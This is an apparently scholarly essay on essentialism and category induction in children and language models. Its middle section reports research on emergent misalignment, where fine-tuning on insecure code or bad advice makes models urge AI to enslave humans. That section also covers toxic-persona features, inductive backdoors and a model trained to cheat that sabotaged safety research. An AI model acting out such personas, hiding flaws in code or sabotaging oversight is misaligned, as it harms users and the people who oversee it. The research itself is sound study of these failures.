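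Gelman and Davidson then argued that for children to rely on a category, its members should share many connected features, such as diet and habitat, and it should differ from other categories in something that matters to how the creature works. In their experiments, one of which contrasted animals with machines, four- and five-year-olds relied on the category. Sloutsky and colleagues objected that Gelman and Davidson had also changed the rule for telling the kinds apart. Children could now use the pattern on the antennae, which the experimenter described as eyes or bolts, so they might just have been matching antennae. From six further experiments with 208 children and adults, Sloutsky and colleagues concluded that ideas about kinds have a negligible effect at ages four and five and gain influence slowly.

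Both sides of this debate accept that adults use categories, but they disagree about where the ability comes from. Gelman's side thinks children start out with assumptions about kinds, while Sloutsky's side thinks children learn those assumptions from statistical patterns. Pretraining a language model consists of learning statistical patterns, so studying language models is a natural way to test how far such learning can go.

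### An invented family tree

Researchers can't control everything a child has heard about fish, but they can get closer with a language model by inventing the things it learns about. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Latent Taxonomies* with two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, in sizes from 70 million to 7 billion weights. They took copies that the developers had saved partway through pretraining and continued training them on the same ordinary text, with some facts about invented things mixed in.

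The facts came from a family tree that forked three times and ended in eight things, with names like "bisder" and "ruper". Each fork had two invented properties, and each thing had all six properties on the path above it. Siblings, which shared the last fork, had all six in common. Things that shared only the first two forks had four in common, and things from opposite halves of the tree had two. The facts appeared only in sentences about one thing and one property, such as "bisder gruffles deakly", in thirty different phrasings. The text never mentioned the tree or named its branches. For 5,000 training steps, four of the 32 passages in every batch consisted of such sentences, which made up about 2 to 4 percent of the text.

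The training text says that bisder chubbles bragely, but not whether its sibling ruper does. Each of the six things outside the pair has its own control property, such as chubbling rourly, which the text also never connects with ruper. After training, Sobotka and colleagues gave the models the words "ruper chubbles" and compared the probability of "bragely" with that of "rourly" and the other control words. The verb is the same in each case and the endings are equally long, so neither grammar nor length favours "bragely". The researchers used twelve phrasings, ten of which had not appeared in the training facts.

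Their measure is the induction advantage. For each phrasing, take the log-probability of the probe property and subtract the average log-probability of the control properties. Then average the result over the phrasings:

induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ<sub>f</sub> [ log *p*(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(C<sub>i</sub> | f(E)) ]

Here E is the target, ruper, and f(E) is a phrasing with the target's name filled in. F is the set of phrasings, P is the probe property, and C is the set of control properties.

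Two phrasings with made-up numbers illustrate the calculation. In the first, the probe has a log-probability of −2 and the six controls have −4, −4.5, −5, −5, −5.5 and −6, which average −5, so the difference is 3. In the second, the probe has −3 and the controls average −4, so the difference is 1. The induction advantage is the average of the two differences, which is 2. With natural logarithms, this means the model assigns the sibling's property about *e*², or 7.4, times the probability of a typical control property. An advantage of zero would mean the two were equally probable.

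The models generalized along the tree. After training, both Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion) assigned the highest probability to the facts in the training text, followed by the sibling's property and then properties from elsewhere in the tree. This pattern held on average over three runs, each with new invented words in new positions. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text but kept the probe and control facts, nothing else connected ruper with bisder, and bisder's property no longer had an advantage.

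This is a clean demonstration that shared features are enough for category-based induction. The text contains nothing about birth, insides or causes, and no word for the category. There is no underlying reason why ruper is like bisder, because the researchers assigned them to the tree at random.

Sobotka and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Each layer of a model turns a word it reads into a list of numbers. After the models learned the facts, things that shared more of the tree had more similar lists, and a clustering program could use the lists to rebuild the whole tree for OLMo 2 and almost all of it for Pythia. The program always produces a tree with even forks, but it put the eight things in the wrong places when run on the models before they learned the facts.

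Such a cluster resembles an essence placeholder in that it is hidden and shared by things in the same category, but it represents only that bisder and ruper are alike. To have a placeholder in Medin and Ortony's sense, the model would also have to treat the likeness as having a cause inside bisder and ruper. The experiment does not test whether the model does this, so it can neither establish it nor rule it out.

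### Size, forgetting and the prompt

When Sobotka and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same facts, the induction advantage shrank as size increased, even though larger models usually do better. It was largest in the smallest model of each family. They suggest that a large model can quickly store each fact separately, with little need to learn the pattern among them, whereas a small model saves capacity by grouping things that share properties. Consistent with this, the larger Pythia models memorized the probe and control facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage across the first 1,000 steps.

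The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Each model kept the learning rate (how much a model changes at each training step) from its original training run, so size was not the only difference between models. Developers also normally give larger models more data, and Sobotka and colleagues think that a larger model might start grouping if it were trained on the facts more often. The result counts against the simple view that a model extends properties more freely as it grows, but it does not show that large models are poor at induction in general.

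More pretraining had the opposite effect from greater size. Copies from later in pretraining mostly ended up with a larger advantage than earlier copies, although the invented words were new to all of them. Training on ordinary text apparently prepares a model to use shared properties. Children also generalize more systematically as they learn more about the world, but we can't tell from this similarity whether models and children learn the same thing.

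Once the invented facts stopped appearing in the training text, both the facts and the generalization faded within a few hundred steps. When Sobotka and colleagues continued training on a second tree that regrouped the same eight names, the old grouping faded, and the models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first tree.

The prompt could override what the models had learned in training. Sobotka and colleagues trained two models of about 1 billion weights for thousands of steps on the shared properties alone, so the models learned which things were alike, but their training data included no probe or control properties. When a few sentences in the prompt assigned such properties, the models extended them along the tree. The prompt then instead listed properties that grouped the things differently. As these examples accumulated, the models began to favour the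 prompt's grouping over the one learned in training, even though the prompt contained only a handful of sentences.

This flexibility with eight meaningless names is not enough to conclude that the models have no belief in essences, even though people who believe in the essence of a group often hold on to that belief in the face of contrary examples. An essentialist who learned that ruper has little in common with bisder might sensibly decide that they were never the same kind. The result is more useful for predicting what models do, because how far a model generalizes a property can depend on the comparisons a user puts in the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training.

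### Penguins, bees and being daxable

In the invented tree, things in the same category are also the most similar, so the experiment can't show whether a model uses the category or just compares ruper with bisder. In real categories, membership and similarity don't always go together. A penguin is a bird but not much like most birds, and a bee has wings and flies but isn't a bird.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested four chat models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters on such cases. They asked questions like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For every category, they included equal numbers of members and non-members. Half of the non-members were very similar to the category and half were very dissimilar. One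 of their similarity measures was based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. On this measure, bees score 0.92 for similarity to birds, while penguins score only 0.82.

The models mostly relied on category membership. By that measure, they answered correctly, "yes" for members and "no" for outsiders, between 79 and 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They usually leaned towards "yes" even for untypical members and "no" even for similar outsiders, though Llama 3 tended towards "yes" for similar outsiders. Among both members and outsiders, however, greater similarity made "yes" more likely. Similarity also affects people's judgments. In a study by Steven Sloman, people who agreed that robins and penguins were both birds were still more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins.

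Rodriguez and colleagues then tried to locate the judgment of membership inside the models. They looked for a part of a model's internal activity that would change the answer to one question when copied in from another. Copying it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids, for example, should turn "no" into "yes". Copying the part they found had the predicted effect 80 to 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions, but only 63 to 67 percent of the time on the hard cases, which were untypical members and similar outsiders. The drop was much smaller, from 86–90 percent to 81–85 percent, when similarity was measured by how people use words.

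Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category and similarity are entangled in these models, which do not represent category membership separately. Some of the drop is unsurprising, because the models' own answers are less reliable in those cases. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that a model must use only categories or only similarity. In this task, the category seems to determine most answers, and similarity seems to affect the model's confidence.

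None of this requires an essence either. If birds in general are daxable, it more or less follows that penguins are, so a model only has to know that penguins are birds. The same goes for toys and dolls, which Rodriguez and colleagues also included, though few people think those have hidden essences.

### A fly, an orangutan and GPT-4

Psychologists have found subtler patterns in how people extend properties, and some of them are hard to reproduce for a learner that only adds up similarities. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) tested eleven of these patterns on 110 people, GPT-3 and the first version of GPT-4. The study asked which argument was stronger in each of 792 pairs about mammals, birds and vehicles. For example, people tend to find "robins have property P, so all birds do" stronger than the same argument with penguins in place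 of robins.

GPT-3 matched people on little except treating arguments with more examples as stronger. GPT-4 matched them much more closely. Like people, it preferred arguments that involved similar things, used typical examples, or drew narrower conclusions, although its preference for typical examples was not clear for mammals. For conclusions about all mammals or all birds, it also preferred arguments with more varied examples. Earlier studies had found this preference in people, but the people in this study did not show it.

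The exception was premise non-monotonicity, which is when adding a fact in support of a conclusion makes the argument weaker. For example, if you learn that flies have some property, you might guess that bees have it too. If you then learn that orangutans also have it, you may become less sure about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects. People in the study mostly reasoned this way. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern in arguments about a particular animal or vehicle. In arguments about a whole category, its judgments clearly matched people's only for birds. Its written explanations often included the claim that an extra example must strengthen the argument.

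A simple count of resemblances cannot produce the human answer, because adding the orangutan does not change how similar the fly is to the bee. A slightly richer similarity theory, the Similarity Coverage Model that Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed in 1990, can. It rates an argument by a weighted average of how similar the examples are to the thing in the conclusion and how well they cover the smallest category that contains everything mentioned.

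Suppose similarity and coverage have equal weight, and take some made-up figures. If the similarity of fly to bee is 0.7 and flies cover insects to a degree of 0.6, the argument from fly to bee scores 0.65. When the orangutan is added, similarity stays at 0.7 because the fly is still the best match for the bee. But the smallest category that includes all three is now animals, which a fly and an orangutan cover poorly, say 0.4, so the score falls to 0.55. The theory uses nested categories but no account of what makes an insect an insect. It accounts for all eleven patterns, so matching people on every one would not be evidence that a model is essentialist. People also showed many of the patterns for vehicles, not only for animals.

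Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may also have made this mistake because it did not account for why it was given those facts. People assume that whoever chose the examples was trying to be helpful, and a helpful person would not bring up an orangutan to make a point about insects. These 2023 results don't tell us what current models do, but they show that a model can match people on similarity and typicality and still miss something about how people weigh evidence.

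### What would separate a label from a nature

None of the experiments discussed so far has made a bare label compete with shared features in a language model. Sobotka and colleagues remark that a label such as "is an animal" is "formally just another property" in their tree. That is true of the tree, and it is also SINC's claim about young children, but experiments still need to test whether a trained model treats a label that way.

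Their method could be adapted to do so. Suppose most of ruper's properties group it with bisder, but the training text also says "ruper is a flurp", and the other flurps are all in the far half of the tree. Bisder has one withheld property and the other flurps have another, and the test is which one the model extends to ruper. A comparison run would replace the label with an ordinary property that ruper shares with the other flurps, stated in as many sentences. If the label has no more effect than the ordinary property, it is one more feature. If it has more, researchers could add properties that ruper shares with bisder until they offset the label, and the number needed would be the label's weight in SINC's sense.

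If a model relied heavily on the label when generalizing, that would not yet be evidence of essentialism, because the model could have learned from English text that nouns after "is a" predict more than most adjectives do. To test whether it also assumes a hidden cause, the experiment would have to vary why flurps are alike while keeping their properties and label the same. One version of the text could say that flurps hum because of something they are born with, and another that they hum because of the wind in their valley.

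The model would then be given a description of a flurp that grew up far from the valley among other creatures, and predict whether it has a second flurp property, one that the text never explained. A question about humming would be too easy, because the answer is in the text. If the model predicts that this flurp has the second property in the version where flurps are born humming, but lacks it in the version where the wind makes them hum, it would be treating the features of flurps as having a common source. Counting matching features would not lead it to do that. A third version would give no reason for the humming. An essentialist model should still predict that the young flurp takes after its parents, even if it now has more in common with the creatures that raised it.

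## The view that models infer a kind of character from conduct

If you see a colleague take money from the tip jar, you will probably stop trusting them with the keys to the building. Misusing keys is a different act from stealing tips, but you connect the two because the colleague now seems dishonest. Some AI researchers think language models generalize from fine-tuning in a similar way. On this view, training a model on an act teaches it what sort of agent performs that act, and the model then takes on the agent's other traits.

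### Carrot-eaters and the moral self

Even young children treat some habits as signs of what kind of person someone is. Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 five- and seven-year-olds about invented people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half the children then heard "She is a carrot-eater", and the other half heard "She eats carrots whenever she can". The children who heard the noun expected such habits to be more stable over time and across situations, even though the second sentence, if anything, makes Rose sound keener on carrots.

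The noun may have led the children to think that eating carrots is part of what Rose is. A simpler explanation is that adults rarely make up a noun for a passing phase, so a child can take the noun as a hint that the habit will last, without supposing that anything inside Rose causes it. The study shows that children expect a carrot-eater to keep eating carrots, but it looked at one trait at a time, so it doesn't show what else they expect of her.

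Adults think moral traits are especially central to who a person is. In *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Depending on the version, Jim comes out unchanged, or he loses the ability to recognize objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his conscience. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

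In a second study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one trait or memory, and rated how different a person would be afterwards, from 0 to 100 percent. The average rating was 61 percent for moral traits such as empathy, 52 percent for other personality traits such as shyness, and 39 percent for memories.

Strohminger and Nichols asked whether Jim would still be the same person without a conscience, but not how he would then behave. So neither study tested whether one bad act changes what people expect in unrelated situations, as in the example of the tip jar and the keys. The best-known evidence that models make this kind of inference comes from an experiment on computer code.

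### A model that learned to write insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 requests for programming help. The requests never mentioned security. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, such as one that might let an attacker read private files, and gave no warning or explanation.

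The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. Unexpectedly, its behavior also changed on questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. Over eight such questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they clashed badly with human values, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

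According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers counted answers below 30 as misaligned and left out answers that made little sense. The 20 percent is therefore the misaligned share of coherent answers to eight questions chosen to bring out bad answers, and it is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

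Two control experiments narrow down the cause. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code, it did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code alone was not enough to cause the effect. It also did not become broadly misaligned when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for security flaws, for example to use in teaching.

This second control is the strongest evidence for the character view, because the code was the same in both cases. If learning to produce flawed code had been enough to cause the other changes in behavior, the request should have made no difference. But the request changes what the code indicates about the programmer. A programmer who writes a flawed program because a teacher asked for one is being helpful, while one who gives a customer a hidden flaw instead of the working program they asked for is careless or malicious.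 Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent it perceives behind the answers.

Another of their comparisons is hard to explain on a simple version of the view. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse did comply, but showed much less of the broad misalignment than the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models, however, usually still refused openly harmful requests. A malicious person would have no obvious reason to refuse to help with a crime. Perhaps refusing is a separate habit that training on the code examples didn't change, or perhaps the character behind the code is a saboteur, who harms people who want honest help but isn't especially willing to help criminals. But if the view can explain either pattern after the fact, neither is strong evidence for it.

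A model's tendency to give misaligned answers also depends on how closely the prompt resembles its training examples. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers, which often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on about 15,000 of these lists. The new model gave misaligned answers too, but mostly when the question, like the training data, started with some numbers and asked for a short list separated by commas. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the format of a computer program.

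The basic result looks like generalizing from character, because wanting to enslave humans fits a malicious character but is unrelated to code in topic or wording. The effect of format suggests that similarity to the training examples still has a large influence on whether the character appears. A defender of the view can say that the model has learned when this character tends to appear, as well as what it is like.

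The effect also grows with the size and ability of the model, and it is almost absent in GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues think this makes sense if the model has to work out the intention behind its training data, which is a fairly advanced inference. With ruper and bisder, larger models instead extended shared properties less, so the explanation suggested there, that models save space by grouping similar things, can't be the whole explanation here. But larger models also learn more from the same number of examples, so the growth with size is only weak evidence that models infer intentions.

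The effect also does not depend on the training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained, and it became misaligned too. If a malicious character is involved, the model could have learned about it from ordinary text.

### Looking for the character inside the model

To find out what changes inside a model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first produced the effect in many other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one subject at a time, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice is asked for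 ten ways to make money quickly, and its list begins with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

The team then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the list of numbers, *x*, that one of the model's layers produces for each word, by adding up patterns from a large collection:

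*x* ≈ *b* + *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>n</sub>*d*<sub>n</sub>

Each *d* is a fixed pattern called a feature, each *z* is how active that feature is at the moment, and *b* is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt list as accurate as possible while keeping almost every *z* at zero. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific, and researchers can often tell what it is by reading the passages that activate it most. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from part of GPT-4o's pretraining text.

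They gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. A rise in activity does not show that a feature causes anything, since it could be a by-product of some other change. To test for causation, they steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers:

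*x*′ = *x* + *αd*

If the feature causes misalignment, a positive *α* should make the original model give misaligned answers, and a negative *α* should make a misaligned model behave better. Ten features stood out on this test. Adding the strongest one to GPT-4o raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 57 percent. Subtracting the same feature removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

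The passages that activated this feature most were quotations from morally dubious people, including a German pilot in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd. The feature was also active when users told the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature (a persona is a character with a typical set of traits).

They suggest the following mechanism. During pretraining, the model learns to write the words of many characters, including nasty ones. Each step of fine-tuning then makes the bad answers more probable, and one way to do this is to strengthen a nasty character. That character does more than give bad advice about cars, so its other conduct becomes more probable too.

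Two further results support this account. In one experiment, the team gave OpenAI's o3-mini higher scores when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad answers to copy. A score carries far less information than a written example, yet misalignment still appeared, which suggests that the model already had something like a malicious character to draw on. In a small share of cases, the model also described itself, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, as having a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy" persona.

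In the other experiment, the team mixed good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level. Broad misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the code examples, were bad.

The steering results are good evidence that the toxic persona feature can cause misalignment, but they don't show that it represents a whole character. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts in 54 percent of answers on one set of tests but caused no factual errors on another. The models trained on wrong advice in science, mathematics, health and car maintenance made such errors in 61 to 92 percent of their answers. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, fiction or scathing reviews, and each leads to a different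 mix of bad behaviour. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model. If these models have a hidden character, it is more like a mixture of several causes than the single hidden cause that essentialists believe in.

### Training on a character directly

If character explains the spread, then training a model on a particular character should affect its behaviour more widely than training it on mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (14 billion). They took users' questions about health, careers and cars from Wang and colleagues' data and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant, a flattering one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned the models on these answers, using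 6,000 for each combination of character and subject. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on Wang and colleagues' wrong advice instead.

The models trained on the evil character became clearly misaligned, while those trained on wrong advice scored close to zero for misalignment. Training on wrong advice also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering the sciences and humanities, while training on the evil character hardly changed them. Su and colleagues conclude that the evil models had acquired a new disposition and kept their knowledge. All three characters carried over to subjects outside the training data. For example, a model trained to flatter people about their health also flattered them about their careers.

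The comparison is not entirely fair, however. GPT-5's instructions for the evil character called for open malice and a wish to cause suffering, and the test then counted answers that showed an intent to harm. A model that had only learned to add malice to every answer would have scored well without having any wider character. Flattery can also be added to an answer on any subject, so its spread from health to careers shows that a manner of speaking can carry over to other subjects, but not that one trait brings others with it. A stricter test would be to train a model on flattery and check whether it also became, say, cowardly or dishonest.

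It is also odd that wrong advice had so little effect, since the same kind of advice made GPT-4o give misaligned answers more than half the time. The models' small size may explain this, because emergent misalignment is usually weaker in small models. If so, the finding that character generalizes much further than wrong advice may not hold for larger models.

Su and colleagues also found that the Qwen model gave more evil answers after training on examples that moved its internal activity further in a direction associated with evil. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, so Wang and colleagues' steering remains the better evidence that something character-like inside a model causes its conduct.

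### Harmless facts about a dictator

All these experiments begin with answers that are harmful, false or unpleasant, but *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) used answers that are each harmless. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. No single fact is enough to identify him, but the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. This result can't be explained by one kind of badness in the training answers spreading to other kinds, as the earlier results perhaps could.

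The model must have combined the facts, since a love of Wagner alone implies nothing about genocide. It inferred a person from scattered details, then inferred conduct that the training data never mentioned, much as the character view predicts. But it could do this by recognizing someone it already had a lot of information about. Texts that mention all these details are nearly always about Hitler, and they also describe his beliefs and actions. So the model doesn't need to attribute to Hitler a hidden nature that caused both his taste in music and his crimes.

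The same team found that the hidden source need not be a character. When they trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. They also trained a model to speak as the good Terminator of the second *Terminator* film, but it behaved like the murderous Terminator of the first film when told that the year was 1984, when that film is set. A nineteenth-century writer has no special nature that a modern one lacks. The model seems to infer whatever best explains the text, which may be a date, a film or a person's morals.

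### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, combine these findings into a general account of AI assistants. The three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and say that others had the main ideas first. Their account starts with pretraining. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To predict what happens next, a model needs some grasp of what David knows and wants. By learning to predict many such texts, it learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems of science fiction.

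A chatbot is a model that continues a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. Later training teaches the model more about what the Assistant is like. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the model that simulates it, as one would distinguish Hamlet from a program that writes his lines. They think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals even if it would be a mistake to attribute any to the model.

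*The persona selection model* sets this out more formally as an update of probabilities. Pretraining gives the model a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Every training example pairs an input *x* with an answer *y*, and training raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of those who would not. The result is still a range of possible characters, and the conversation can shift it further. In symbols, for each possible character *c*:

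*P*(*c* | examples) ∝ *P*(*c*) × *p*(*y*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *c*) × *p*(*y*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub>, *c*) × …

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. An example with just three possible Assistants and made-up probabilities shows how quickly such an update can work. The second column gives the chance that each Assistant would hide a security flaw in code when the user asked for ordinary help.

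| Character | Chance of insecure code | Before training | After one example | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 2% | 94% | 44% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 30% | 5% | 35% | 35% | 16% |
| Malicious | 90% | 1% | 21% | 62% | 84% |

After one insecure answer, for instance, the malicious character gets 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, which is 21 percent of the three characters' total of about 0.043. Suppose the malicious character would threaten humanity half the time when asked the question about ruling the world, and the others never would. The chance of such a threat then rises from 0.5 percent before training to 42 percent after three examples unrelated to ruling the world.

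The table also explains the control experiment. If the user asks for a security flaw, all three characters might supply one 90 percent of the time. Insecure code is then equally likely from each of them, so the probabilities don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising the child for playing a bully in a school play. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led it to sabotage safety research, but not when the training prompts had asked it to cheat.

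Real fine-tuning does not follow this arithmetic exactly. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment caused by 6,000 insecure ones. With the probabilities in the table, 120 secure answers would offset only about 72 insecure ones. Marks and colleagues themselves find the strict claim that fine-tuning is only an update of this kind somewhat too strong for the evidence. The arithmetic is more useful for predicting which way behaviour will shift than how far.

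Marks and colleagues also cite a model trained on statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, which fits the idea that it was learning about a character. They also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and Claude wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's later training is unlikely to have rewarded it. Claude seems to have filled a gap in the Assistant's character with what it had read about AIs.

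Studies of internal activity also show that models use many of the same features for the Assistant as for characters in ordinary text. Marks and colleagues warn that features learned from ordinary text may be easier for researchers to interpret. If so, researchers would miss whatever is new in the Assistant, and the evidence for this view would look stronger than it is.

They don't claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, that a model always stays in character, or that the character explains everything a chatbot does. One of their experiments shows why the last point is still open. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads", which led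 to the harmless problem, 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The pretrained model it came from showed no such bias. The Assistant's preferences had affected what a different speaker said, which should not happen if the model simply simulated each character separately.

### How far this resembles essentialism

Part of the persona selection model resembles essentialism, though Marks and colleagues do not describe it that way. In it, a hidden character lies behind visible conduct, as an essence is supposed to, and lets a language model connect acts that have little else in common. An essentialist about honesty would also link the tip jar to the keys.

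The resemblance is weaker in permanence. Essences are supposed to last, and the children expected Rose to remain a carrot-eater. The probabilities in the persona selection model can change with every new example, and a long enough conversation can shift them too. The character also has definite content, such as malice or sarcasm, whereas an essence can be a placeholder for something unknown.

Su and colleagues claim that fine-tuning gives a model a lasting disposition. This could be true even if the model has no beliefs about anyone's nature. The persona selection model is closer to the question of essentialist reasoning because, under it, the language model infers something about the Assistant's character.

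Even that inference doesn't require a belief in essences. The table shows how often each type of character writes insecure code, but not why. The inference would work equally well if hiding flaws and threatening humanity merely tended to occur together in stories, as strong fingers and mountain holidays do in climbers. The experiments in which researchers asked for the insecure code count against a crude form of essentialism. Someone who habitually explained conduct by people's natures might think badly of the programmer whatever the customer had asked for, but the models did not become malicious when the request was enough to explain the code.

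## What generic sentences teach people about a group

If language models learned essentialism from text, they must have learned it from some kind of sentence, and the usual candidate is the generic sentence, such as "girls like pink". Generic wording made no difference when people judged the altered Vulpans, but most research on generics concerns beliefs about groups of people, where psychologists often do find effects. They disagree about what the listener learns. Some think the listener comes to believe that girls share a hidden nature, while others think the listener learns only that girls are alike and has to work out the reason from other clues.

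### The Zarpie picture books

Many later studies adapt an experiment from *Cultural transmission of social essentialism* (Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek, 2012). The researchers showed preschool children and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented group. Each of its sixteen pages showed one Zarpie with one feature, such as eating flowers. The Zarpies wore similar clothes but otherwise looked quite different, so the pictures alone gave little reason to think of them as a natural kind.

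Everyone saw the same pictures, but the wording varied. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers". Others heard specific sentences, such as "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers", and a third group heard sentences without the name, such as "This one loves to eat flowers". The researchers then asked why a Zarpie behaved as it did, whether a child would inherit Zarpie features, and how far a feature of one Zarpie extended to others. Participants who had heard generics gave more essentialist answers than those who had not. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) report in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* that such effects lasted at least several days, and that later experiments found them starting to appear by about age three.

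In the 2012 study, the researchers also told some parents that Zarpies were a distinct kind of people with their own biological and cultural traits. These parents used more generics than other parents when talking about Zarpies with their children. If essentialist beliefs lead parents to use more generics, and hearing generics leads children to form those beliefs, parents could pass the beliefs on without stating them.

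The instructions given to parents mentioned distinctness, biology and culture together, so we can't tell which of these led them to speak generically. Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, separated these factors in adults. People who believed that a category was a real kind spontaneously produced more generics about it, whether they thought nature or society had made it one. A parent who says "Zarpies eat flowers" therefore probably thinks that Zarpies are a group worth generalizing about, but may have no view about their nature.

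Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes (2021) tested again how generics affect listeners, in a preregistered online study of 204 children. They reported that generics strengthened the beliefs that Zarpies' features come from causes inside them and that the category is inflexible, so that a Zarpie who is supposed to love flowers could not love crackers instead.

These beliefs are closer to the core of essentialism than a willingness to generalize is, so the result supports the essentialist account, though how strongly depends on the questions. In Zarpie experiments, researchers often ask children whether a Zarpie does something because it is a Zarpie. A child who agrees may mean that the behavior is in Zarpies' nature or that Zarpies bring up their children that way. If researchers combine these answers with answers about birth into one essentialism score, the score can rise even when beliefs about birth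 stay the same.

### Sixteen sentences and a biased coin

Zhang, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning about Inductive Potential from Generic Statements*, proposed a mathematical account of what listeners infer from generic sentences. The account has to explain why someone who hears that Zarpies eat flowers also expects Zarpies to be alike in ways nobody has mentioned. Two members of the team, Leslie and Rhodes, also worked on the 2012 study.

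It assumes that some features are linked to a kind and others aren't. A linked feature is more common among the kind's members than it would be without the link. The kind's coherence, θ, is the chance that any given feature is linked to it, and represents the kind's inductive potential. θ is fairly high for climbers and low for pedestrians. A listener has to estimate θ for Zarpies, much as someone might estimate a coin's bias by tossing it. A coin that lands heads sixteen times out of sixteen probably favours heads.

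In this model, a generic counts as heads because "Zarpies eat flowers" is true only if eating flowers is a linked feature. The specific sentence, "This Zarpie eats flowers", is harder to score. It is true whenever the Zarpie in view eats flowers, so a listener who takes it literally learns nothing about the kind. A less literal listener will wonder why the speaker didn't use the generic.

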